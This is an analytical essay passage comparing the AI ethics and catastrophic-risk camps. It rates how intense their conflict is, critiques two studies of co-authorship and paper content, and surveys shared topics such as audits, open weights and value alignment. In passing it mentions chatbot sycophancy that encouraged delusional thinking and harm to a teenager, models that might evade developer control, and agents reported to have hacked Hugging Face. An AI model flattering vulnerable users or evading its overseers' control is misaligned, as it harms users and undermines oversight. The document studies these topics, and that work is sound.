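They do not represent the ethics camp. Texas Public Radio's guide to the debate lists "AI as a normal technology" separately from AI ethics. Their disagreement with the catastrophic-risk camp is mostly about how fast and how far AI will develop, whereas Gebru's is also about eugenics, labour and who holds power. They also praise effective altruism, which Gebru is unlikely to do in her papers. Their concessions show that a critic of extinction warnings can learn something from the other side, or at least agree with it, but not that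 the ethics camp has done so.

### Rating 2026

The ratings cover the year to mid-October. The ratings for organised coalitions are based on the declaration, the London march and the Washington assembly, not on endorsements of bills. The ratings for public argument exclude Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Indicator | Organised coalitions, both camps | Ethics camp, public argument | Catastrophic-risk camp, public argument |
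|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions | Moderate: common demands for accountability, different priorities | Moderate: support for regulation, rejection of extinction as its basis | Moderate: the same split from the other side |
| Perceived threat | Low: participants mainly feared companies | High: alarm that the industry's story had taken over public debate | Moderate: fear that people would dismiss real warnings as marketing |
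| Unwillingness to compromise | Low: endorsement "in spirit" and room for supplementary statements | Moderate: few direct offers to accept or refuse | Low: continued attempts to recruit people with other concerns |
| Bad motives imputed | Low: accusations aimed at companies and their funders | High: claims that the industry manipulated the public | Moderate: critics portrayed as cynics |
| Substantive engagement | Low: lists of principles with little discussion of evidence | High conflict: attention to who was speaking more than to the case for the risk | Moderate: detailed replies about motives, less about effects |
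| **Overall** | **Low** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The low rating for coalitions partly reflects who took part. An invitation to New Orleans appealed most to people who could already tolerate each other, and the four best-known ethics institutes were not there. The high rating for the ethics camp's public argument is less secure than the same rating for 2023, because it depends heavily on an article by Ball, a science writer who shares Bender's criticisms but does not work in the field. Without it, the evidence on motives and engagement would be too thin for a high rating, and the overall result would probably be moderate.

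## Silence and hostility in research papers

The ratings so far rely mostly on what people wrote for the public or signed during campaigns. Many researchers in both fields rarely do either, but they all write papers. Two pairs of researchers have recently analysed thousands of these papers to see how far AI ethics and AI safety have separated. Their "safety" category is much wider than the catastrophic-risk camp. It includes people who study whether a model works on unfamiliar data, many of whom may have no opinion about extinction.

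### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keyword search had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

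Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then scored each author the same way, using all of that person's papers. They left out people with a single paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, which *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) defines as the tendency of individuals to connect with others who share similar attributes. Here, two authors are connected if they wrote a paper together, and the attribute is their field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the connections between authors were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

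### What 83.1% means

A homophily of 83.1% is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these 2,236 people chose co-authors at random, the share of connections within a field would be about

(1,233² + 1,003²) ÷ 2,236² ≈ 50.5%.

So half of the connections would stay within a field even if nobody cared about fields at all.

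However, this calculation ignores the other 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who count as mixed. It matters a great deal what happened to them. The three homophily figures contain a clue. For every connection between the fields, a figure of 73.5% implies 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 connections among safety authors, and 68.2% implies 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 among ethics authors. Together they give

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

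which is exactly the headline figure. The calculation has room for only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

If the labels work as described, Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% homophily figure must include mixed authors, who used keywords from both fields. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never write a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety keywords and only ethics keywords, so without mixed authors homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the field whose keywords that author used more. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but about half of the authors in the network are not exclusive to either. The chance baseline could be anywhere from 50% to 66%, depending on how they divided the mixed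 authors.

There is a further problem, because a shared paper affects the labels of everyone who wrote it. Suppose everyone writes two papers, half of all papers are about safety, and nobody considers a co-author's field. Two people who have written a safety paper together each have one other paper. If it is also about safety, the author is labelled safety. If it is about ethics, the label could go either way. Each of the two therefore has a three-in-four chance of the safety label, and the chance that their labels match is

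(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%.

This is well above one-half, even though by assumption nobody prefers their own field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels across the same network, and the shuffled labels almost never showed as much separation. But shuffling breaks the link between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so the test doesn't correct for this effect. The real separation between the fields is probably milder than comparing 83% with 50% suggests.

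### The mixed half

Of these authors, 51% are mixed, but this is less encouraging than it seems because an author needs very little to qualify. Someone who writes about jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) one year and hate speech the next is mixed, because the first is a safety keyword and the second an ethics one. So is someone who uses "interpretability", from the safety list, and "transparency", from the ethics list, in one paper. Both could qualify without having read anything about the dispute between the fields.

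Chance would also produce more mixed authors than this. If an author had two papers drawn at random from the collection, the probability of being mixed would be 1 − 0.446² − 0.459², or 59%, and with three papers it would be 81%. So people do specialise, but about half of those who publish repeatedly have at least used vocabulary from both fields.

### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety author to each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and is fragile. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results concern authors.

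The comparison with chance weakens this conclusion. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. In almost any network with a few very well-connected people, the shortest chains run through them. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains running through the top 1% of those who remained from 58% to zero, but the same happened with shuffled labels. The best-connected authors also aren't policy brokers in the framework's sense, and some may simply run large laboratories.

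The distances between researchers are more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so the fields are further apart than chance would make them. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could do so, compared with 23.6% within safety. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. This looks more like one loosely connected field and one denser field than two closed camps.

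### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read their rivals' work, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the papers' contents instead. The revised version of the study, which first appeared in March, covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers come from that field's two main conferences. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers come from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organisations, and some individual researchers.

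Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two axes. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, or with the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. The combinations of high and low scores on the two axes give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Case for | Case against |
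|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Exposes hidden assumptions and shows whose evidence counts | Can turn into personal attacks and drive away newcomers |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 | Avoids friction in the short term | Leaves stereotypes and real disagreements unexamined |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Keeps both fields visible and coalitions intact | Lets shared problems go unstudied, and invites lip service |
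| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Allows joint work without hiding disagreement | Isn't always possible, and may dilute criticism |

An ethics researcher's paper on how companies train models on human feedback, a standard safety topic, scores 1 for engagement unless it addresses safety researchers' positions. A passing citation scores 2, which also counts as low. A polemic against the other field could score 4 for engagement and 1 for integration.

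### A language model as judge

Reading 3,555 papers in full would take people months, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model. For each paper, they had it produce up to three supporting quotations, a short explanation, the two scores, and a note of whether the paper referred to the other field.

They checked its scores against human judgement on 272 papers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Raw percentage agreement would be misleading, because two raters who each labelled a random 95% of papers disengaged would agree about 90% of the time.

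Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration when the human ratings were independent, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the raters read the model's reasons and reconsidered. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the model's reasons could have included a passage that a rater missed. But people also tend to accept a fluent explanation they have just read, so the first two figures better indicate how far an independent reader would agree with the model.

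Moderate agreement is good enough for the main result but not for the small categories. If 1% of the papers the judge labeled disengaged were really confrontational, the number of confrontational papers would double, rising by 34, but the share of disengaged papers would fall only from 95.4% to 94.5%.

### Mostly silence

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total, and fewer than one in 100 papers were confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show that it was deliberate. Someone who proves a theorem about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in welfare offices, and most papers in any science ignore the positions of neighboring fields. No comparable figure exists for, say, economists and sociologists, so it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

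The silence is also incomplete. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field or its literature. The two collections are nearly equal in size, so about a third of all papers do refer to the other field, but most of those still count as disengaged because they mention it only in passing.

The word "confrontation" also needs caution, because neither axis measures tone. A courteous paper that discusses the other field's arguments at length, rejects them and proposes no joint framework would fall into the same category as a rant. The thirty-two papers in this category are therefore one-sided critiques, not necessarily all hostile.

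The two fields differ most in how confrontational they are when they engage with each other. Among papers with high engagement, 26 of the 47 from ethics (55%) were confrontational, against 6 of the 44 from safety (14%). The rest were bridging. This fits Häggström's impression that the hostility was lopsided. Ethics researchers were also less likely to cite the other field at all.

Part of the difference could come from what each field publishes. Ethics conferences accept critical essays, while laboratories mostly release experiments, in which citing work on fairness takes little effort and doesn't commit researchers to a position. The choice of sources matters too. Gebru and Torres published their paper on eugenics in *First Monday*, which the ethics collection doesn't include. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing and would be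 more likely to be rude.

### The case for confrontation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, especially work on problems that the two fields share. But they take confrontation more seriously than most people who write about reconciliation. They argue that confrontation, at its best, reveals assumptions that people in a field no longer notice, for example that a narrow technical benchmark should count for more than a study of how people use a system. It can also show who decides what counts as "real" safety research or "serious" ethics, and which problems deserve funding.

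Their data give this some support. They sorted the risks and remedies in each paper into categories belonging to one field or the other. Safety categories made up 17% of the total in disengaged ethics papers. In confrontational ethics papers they made up 30%, close to the 33% and 39% in the two modes with high integration. Critics in the ethics field evidently cover much of what safety researchers work on. This doesn't show that they cover it fairly, and a critique of safety research could hardly avoid mentioning its subjects.

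Joint work between the two camps can leave out fundamental objections, and supporters of bridging can easily miss this. Suppose a company invites an ethics researcher to help design a joint test of a facial recognition system. The safety team wants to know whether someone can fool the system, and she adds a measure of how often it misidentifies people with darker skin. Both parts of the test are useful. But if she believes that the police should not have the system at all, the joint test has no place for that objection, which she could have made in a hostile paper. Her name on the test may also help the company sell the product.

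Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this risk. They left aside cases where the two fields' goals may be incompatible, and admit they may therefore underestimate the other three modes when bridging "might dilute meaningful AI governance". They also want researchers to distinguish factual disputes from conflicts of values, so that cooperation doesn't produce false consensus.

The defence applies only to confrontation that rests on careful reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticise hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media, which they think harden divisions and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views. Their examples of bad confrontation include attributing malign intent to the founders of AI safety and dismissing ethics research as "non-technical".

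### Too little informed conflict

The two camps quarrel in public, but in research papers the obstacle to learning may be too little conflict. Most of this research would fall on the low-conflict side of the upside-down U. Even the 163 papers outside the disengaged group rarely attack a specific claim. Of the 1,254 stances the judge recorded in them, 71% endorsed a risk or remedy, 26% qualified it, and 1.4% contested it.

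The two studies provide evidence on only one or two of the five conflict indicators. Substantive engagement is low, and if one-sided critiques are rare, accusations of bad faith must be rare too. Neither study measured how threatened researchers feel or whether they would compromise, so there is too little evidence to rate the conflict overall.

Silence could still be a symptom of hostility, if researchers stay away from the other field because they expect abuse. For most of these papers indifference is the simpler explanation, since researchers writing a technical paper on unfamiliar data would have little occasion to cite the other field anyway. Roytburg and Miller mention that engineers may also ignore ethics research without any ill will because they find its recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, too general to build into a system. Avoidance is more plausible among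 the minority whose work is close to the boundary between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated data, so someone could fairly easily look for avoidance by checking whether engagement fell after the quarrels of 2023.

The fields' language has been converging despite the silence between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts by year and found that safety and ethics papers had grown more alike, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. Shared interests could explain this, but so could the spread of AI writing tools that make prose sound similar. If the interests are shared, researchers may be rediscovering ideas that the other field already has because the two fields don't talk.

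The hypothesis concerns *informed* conflict, so more insults would not help. The joint conference tracks that Roytburg and Miller suggest, with review panels drawn from both fields, would be closer to that. The mild threat of rejection by a reviewer from the other field would give authors a reason to learn what that reviewer would object to. Roytburg and Miller note that even the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where they presented their study, tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

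These findings are consistent with the higher ratings for the public argument. Papers are a poor guide to social media, campaigns and lobbying, partly because reviewers tend to remove insults. Both collections also end in 2025, before the Pro-Human declaration and Coxon's resignation. Averaging the loud public quarrel and the quiet literature into a "moderate" level of conflict would be a mistake. A researcher who sees the other camp only through hostile posts, and never through its evidence, may feel too much conflict while having too little informed disagreement with that camp.

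## Topics on which the two camps clash least

Under the moderate-conflict hypothesis, whether rivals learn from each other depends on what they disagree about as well as how fiercely they disagree. The hypothesis does not predict learning when both sides are defending core beliefs. The two camps should therefore learn more from arguing about how to test a model than from arguing about whether extinction matters more than discrimination, even if the same people take part in both arguments.

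It is hard to tell from a topic's name which beliefs are in dispute. Two camps that both distrust AI companies may disagree only about remedies for corporate power, even though the topic seems to involve core beliefs. The seemingly technical decision to publish a model raises the question of who should control AI at all.

### Fifteen themes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared topics in the 163 papers they had not classed as disengaged. They had a language model list the risks and remedies central to each paper and record the paper's stance on each. The model then grouped the resulting 94 codes into 15 themes. The table shows a leading code from each theme and the share of papers that received it in each of the three remaining modes: coexistence, confrontation and bridging.

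| Theme | A leading code | Coexistence (72) | Confrontation (32) | Bridging (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for safety claims | Evaluation and benchmarking | 67% | 34% | 49% |
| Limits of technical protection | Technical safety interventions | 67% | 47% | 59% |
| Legitimate choice of values | Human–AI value misalignment | 42% | 38% | 34% |
| Safety in social context | Neglect of that context | 29% | 34% | 37% |
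| Unequal social costs | Bias and discrimination | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Catastrophe and its framing | Critique of AI concepts and narratives | 4% | 28% | 24% |
| Human responsibility | Human oversight | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Openness and security | Malicious exploitation of AI | 24% | 0% | 15% |
| Information and freedom | Surveillance and privacy | 12% | 9% | 20% |
| Public oversight | Independent auditing | 10% | 12% | 15% |
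| Autonomy and care | Manipulation | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Concentrated control | Concentration of AI power | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| Races between developers | Competitive pressure | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Protection for AI systems | Legal protections | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Safety of many systems together | Correlated failures | 4% | 3% | 2% |

The most common theme, whether the evidence for safety claims is good enough, appears in 53 of the 71 ethics papers (75%) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76%). The framing of catastrophe is more closely tied to argument between the fields: 44% of both the confrontational and the bridging papers discuss it, compared with 21% of the coexistence papers. After correction for multiple tests, however, openness was the only theme whose share differed significantly between any two modes.

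This difference may have more to do with computer security, which critics of the other field rarely discuss, than with whether companies should publish their models. The most common code under openness is malicious exploitation, and no confrontational paper received it.

Only 17 of the 1,254 stances contest a risk or remedy, which is surprisingly few for a collection that includes 32 one-sided critiques. The wording of the codes may partly explain this. Ten of the confrontational papers received a code for the risk of misleading claims about AI's capabilities and safety. A paper that accuses safety researchers of exaggeration would count as *endorsing* that risk, so an attack on the other field can look like agreement.

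Nobody compared these codes with an independent human reading. The two fields' papers also didn't differ significantly on any theme, but this is weak evidence that they are alike. For a theme found in about 30% of papers, with 15 themes to test, the gap between the fields would have to reach roughly

2.94 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/71 + 1/92)) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 percentage points, to count as significant. And all 163 papers come from researchers who already engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. The results don't describe the other 95% of papers, let alone the campaigners.

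### Tests, audits and incident reports

Both camps want outsiders to test AI systems, and both have doubts about the existing tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote examples from each side. Eriksson and colleagues, from the ethics side, complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. Levinstein and Herrmann, from the safety side, found that probes meant to show whether a model represents a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Both complaints are about validity, and a researcher can accept either without changing their mind about which harms matter most.

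The ethics camp has a well-known example of a successful audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released versions with smaller gaps. Catastrophic-risk researchers want outside testers to have similar influence when a model might help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control.

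The two camps disagree about what to test and when. Safety evaluators usually want results before a company releases a model, whereas many ethics researchers want to know what happens after a welfare office or police force has used it for a year. A law could require both kinds of testing, so the dispute is over methods and budgets.

Researchers have made little use of this common ground. Public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that build bridges, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do so. It also appears in seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. The numbers are small, but ethics researchers seem to raise public oversight more often when criticising the safety field than when working with it.

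Incident reporting is in principle even easier to agree on, because neither camp benefits when companies hide their failures. In 2025, Longpre and more than 30 co-authors proposed that developers accept standard flaw reports from outsiders and promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith. The co-authors included Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works mainly on the risks of advanced systems.

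The difficulty with incident reporting is deciding what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 focuses on dangers such as a loss of control that injures someone. The EU's AI Act defines incidents more broadly for high-risk systems, including breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so wrongly refusing someone benefits could qualify. Each camp can ask for the incidents it cares about to be included without excluding the other's. However, only about eight of the 163 papers discuss incident reporting, so there is little sign of agreement or argument about it in research.

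### Children, weapons and corporate power

Harm to children from chatbots has brought campaigners from both camps together quickly. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. For people who work on present harms, the case is about a company selling an unsafe product to a child. Catastrophic-risk campaigners can agree, and they have another reason to support testing and liability, because rules for chatbots might set a precedent for more dangerous systems.

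Both camps are concerned with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Safety researchers study it, and a paper that Moore and colleagues presented at the ethics field's main conference in 2025 found that chatbots sometimes encouraged delusional thinking in simulated therapy, probably because of sycophancy. But few researchers have followed this up. In a collection of papers that ends in July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged just five with psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI, and five with sycophancy.

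The two camps disagree here only about remedies. Requiring companies to verify users' ages could force everyone to hand over identity documents, which worries privacy advocates in the ethics camp. This disagreement concerns a secondary belief, and privacy advocates would have the same argument with a parents' group.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have united the camps for longer. Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017, the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of cheap killer drones, and the campaign screened it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

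The institute's main fear was that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction. Ethics researchers are more likely to object that machines reduce people to data, misidentify some groups more than others, and tie technology companies to the military. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would suit both camps, but software that recommends targets for a person to approve might divide them. In 2018 Meredith Whittaker helped organise opposition at Google to Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees protested, even though a human would still make the decisions.

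The two camps have little to quarrel about on autonomous weapons because hardly anyone in either defends them. For the same reason, they may have little to learn from each other on this topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's lists of 116 specific risks have no separate category for autonomous weapons in either field. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on these weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining, but it only called for more talks.

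Corporate power is more complicated, because the ethics camp holds as a policy core belief that it is behind most of AI's harms. But many people in the catastrophic-risk camp agree that a few companies should not decide everyone's future. One could go further and argue that both kinds of harm have the same source, since an unaccountable company can deploy a biased system or a dangerous one. If so, the camps could oppose the companies together without agreeing on how capable AI will become.

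The two camps would still have to choose a remedy for corporate power. Breaking up the largest developers would reduce their political influence, but it might also create more competitors who skip safety tests to stay ahead. Licences might limit such competitors, but they would increase the largest developers' influence. Because the catastrophic-risk camp has only secondary beliefs at stake here, the two camps can probably learn more from each other by discussing corporate power than weapons, although the discussion would be less comfortable.

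### Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run and modify the model, and the company cannot undo the release. Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp would withhold the weights of the most capable models because users can remove the safeguards with further training. Critics reply that withholding weights leaves a few companies in control and makes it hard for outsiders to study the models.

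Mozilla published a joint statement on openness at the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that tight corporate control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both signed, so support for the statement extended beyond the ethics camp.

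Openness also divides people within the ethics camp. Auditors need access to models, but people who help victims of deepfake pornography have seen how downloadable image generators are misused. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Varshney's warning that open access may itself be "colonial if the cost of access is too high", because free weights are of little use to people who can't afford the computers to run them.

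The dispute over releasing model weights is easier to manage when people discuss particular releases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. If an open model helps a novice write a phishing email no better than existing tools do, phishing is a poor reason to restrict it. If it substantially helps someone make a pathogen, a critic of corporate power could support a restriction and still want public laboratories to have access. The belief that weights should be withheld is secondary for most of the catastrophic-risk camp, so the dispute meets the hypothesis's requirement even when the other side is defending a core belief.

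### Whose values, and whether extinction comes first

Papers from the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values. Methods for learning what people want, which safety researchers call reward modelling, appear in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, but only 10% of the disengaged papers. Bridging researchers apply these methods to ethical questions. Critics object that nobody can combine the conflicting values of millions of people into one target.

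*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023 where safety and ethics researchers discussed this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a safety researcher, presented an argument he had developed with Simon Zhuang. They had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the features a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes value from the features it ignores.

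Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if each feature is what a different person cares about. Suppose a recommender system divides 12 units of quality equally among three communities, so that each has 4. If its score counts only the first two, it can improve that score by giving them 6 each and the third nothing. The excluded community not only misses the improvement but also loses what it had. A standard argument for taking AI safety seriously therefore also supports including more people. Some in the audience thought the result might not hold for real systems, where different people's wants are often connected.

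Workshop participants also heard about a practical attempt at inclusion, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the American population, to vote on principles for a chatbot and suggest their own. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and was slightly less biased. But participants worried that keeping only the principles with broad support would favour majority opinion. After a similar presentation from Google DeepMind, they questioned whether a private company should run a democratic exercise.

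Value alignment includes disputes at several levels. Disputes over how to collect people's preferences are secondary, and evidence can help resolve them. Disputes over whether a company may decide whose preferences count belong to the policy core, and those over whether conflicting moral views should be combined at all may involve deeper beliefs.

The two camps' policy core beliefs clash most clearly over extinction framing. Swoboda and colleagues mention a June 2023 meeting at which Gebru questioned how much serious attention worries about existential risk deserved. In 2022, Raji and colleagues argued that fear of losing control of AI assumes it works, when many deployed systems don't. That objection still applies to much welfare and policing software, but less to the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think much of the confrontation they found is about how capable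 AI can become, not about moral values, and Brennan sees the public dispute the same way.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that stories about existential risk increase American anxiety about China winning an AI race, and that the resulting tension may contribute to the risk those stories describe. People who fear extinction have good reason to take this criticism seriously. They could change how they talk about China, or which export controls they support, and still consider extinction just as important.

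### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the camps' concerns directly by rejecting the usual separation between social harms and existential ones. The conventional "decisive" hypothesis involves a sudden disaster, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

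She describes four stages. A disturbance, such as a faulty model, enters one part of society and then spreads to connected parts. The effects reinforce one another, and eventually the whole system reaches a threshold where a small additional shock can transform it. She compares this to climate change, because no single emission does much harm.

Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war. Ethics researchers already study most of these problems, apart from the attack.

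A simple model with invented numbers shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100, disruptions remove 6 points a year, and institutions restore 4. After 25 years, resilience is

100 − 25 × (6 − 4) = 50,

and a shock of 60 that society would once have survived is now fatal. But if institutions restore 6 points a year, nothing accumulates. The question for researchers is therefore whether the damage outpaces recovery.

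Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be irreversible, since economies recovered. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity is realistic, and proposes that regulators in each sector monitor disruptions and share data, while a central body oversees the most advanced systems.

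*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) welcomes the attention to society but considers gradual scenarios like hers "rather unlikely". One of its objections is that these scenarios assume AI will keep advancing while people steadily lose power. Her scenario also depends heavily on the attack on the power grids. An attack on that scale would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

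Researchers have still taken up the idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites it as related work, and *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that safety researchers should study labour, because a decline in shared prosperity could destabilise society. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harms that build up through everyday use of AI, whether or not they end in collapse. This broader meaning may appeal more to the ethics camp, but it no longer explains how social harms become existential.

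The hypothesis connects the two camps by replacing a dispute about priorities with questions about cause and effect. An ethics researcher who documents how surveillance discourages protest would also supply evidence about resilience. But the idea could make discrimination seem important only as a step towards catastrophe. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. Someone who wrongly loses benefits has a serious complaint even if society remains stable.

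### Sociotechnical safety

The other proposal for connecting the two camps is to redefine safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the usual technical research agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the present and potential dangers of advanced AI. This approach treats a system as part of the institutions around it, including their incentives and power relations.

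Researchers from either camp could find it useful to study how people and organizations use a system, as well as how it performs technically. A hospital program might detect infections accurately in tests but raise so many false alarms that nurses ignore it. An emergency off-switch might work perfectly, but no executive would use it because shutting down the model would cost the company a fortune. A purely technical evaluation would miss both problems.

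The sociotechnical approach to AI safety has supporters in both camps. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts Lazar and Nelson's article first on its reading list. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute contributed to Curtis, Iyer and colleagues' *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), which acknowledges past conflict between the camps but finds considerable overlap in what they want from AI.

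One objection to broadening the meaning of "safety" is that it hides differences in priority. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, who accuses advocates of deliberately confusing existential risk with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. His example caricatures research on discrimination, which also covers wrongful arrests and refused loans. But he is right that existential risk is a separate problem, and a safety institute that works on both still has to decide how to divide its budget.

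Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find it unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice or how it differs from other safety research. They suggest that calls for this approach may partly explain why more safety papers than ethics papers discuss both fields' concerns without really combining them. A safety team could add a paragraph on social context to its report without changing its tests. The label would help more if it came with a commitment, such as letting people who use a system or are subject to it help decide what counts as a failure.

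### Whether easy topics lead to hard ones

There is too little evidence to rate every topic on all five conflict indicators, so the conflict ratings below are overall judgements.

| Topic | Conflict | Beliefs mainly in dispute | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and audits | Low | Secondary: what to test, when and by whom | Moderate: many papers and similar policy demands |
| Incident reporting | Low | Secondary: what counts as an incident | Weak: few papers, some joint proposals |
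| Chatbot harms to children | Low | Secondary: age checks and other safeguards | Moderate for campaigns, weak for research |
| Autonomous weapons | Low | Secondary: which military uses to ban | Weak: public campaigns only |
| Corporate power | Moderate | Secondary beliefs about remedies against an ethics core belief | Moderate: shared demands, little debate about remedies |
| Open-weight models | Moderate | Secondary beliefs about release against core beliefs about control | Weak: disagreement within the camps as well as between them |
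| Value alignment | Moderate | Several levels, from methods to who may decide | Moderate: the main meeting point in papers |
| Extinction framing | High | Policy core: which harms come first and how likely catastrophe is | Strong: public disputes since 2023, and many papers |

The sorting mostly works, but it isn't an independent test of the hypothesis, because the level of belief and the level of conflict were judged from the same evidence. The topics with the least conflict aren't obviously the best for learning. The camps already agree so much on weapons and children that neither has much reason to study the other's arguments. Under the hypothesis, the best topics for learning would be corporate power, open weights and parts of value alignment.

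Some evidence suggests that easy topics help people avoid hard ones. Evaluation is most common in the coexistence papers, which don't discuss the other field's positions in any depth. A central complaint of the ethics camp is the exploitation of workers who label data and filter content. Five of the 32 confrontational papers discuss it, compared with one of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 72 coexistence papers. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the Pro-Human declaration also left out data workers.

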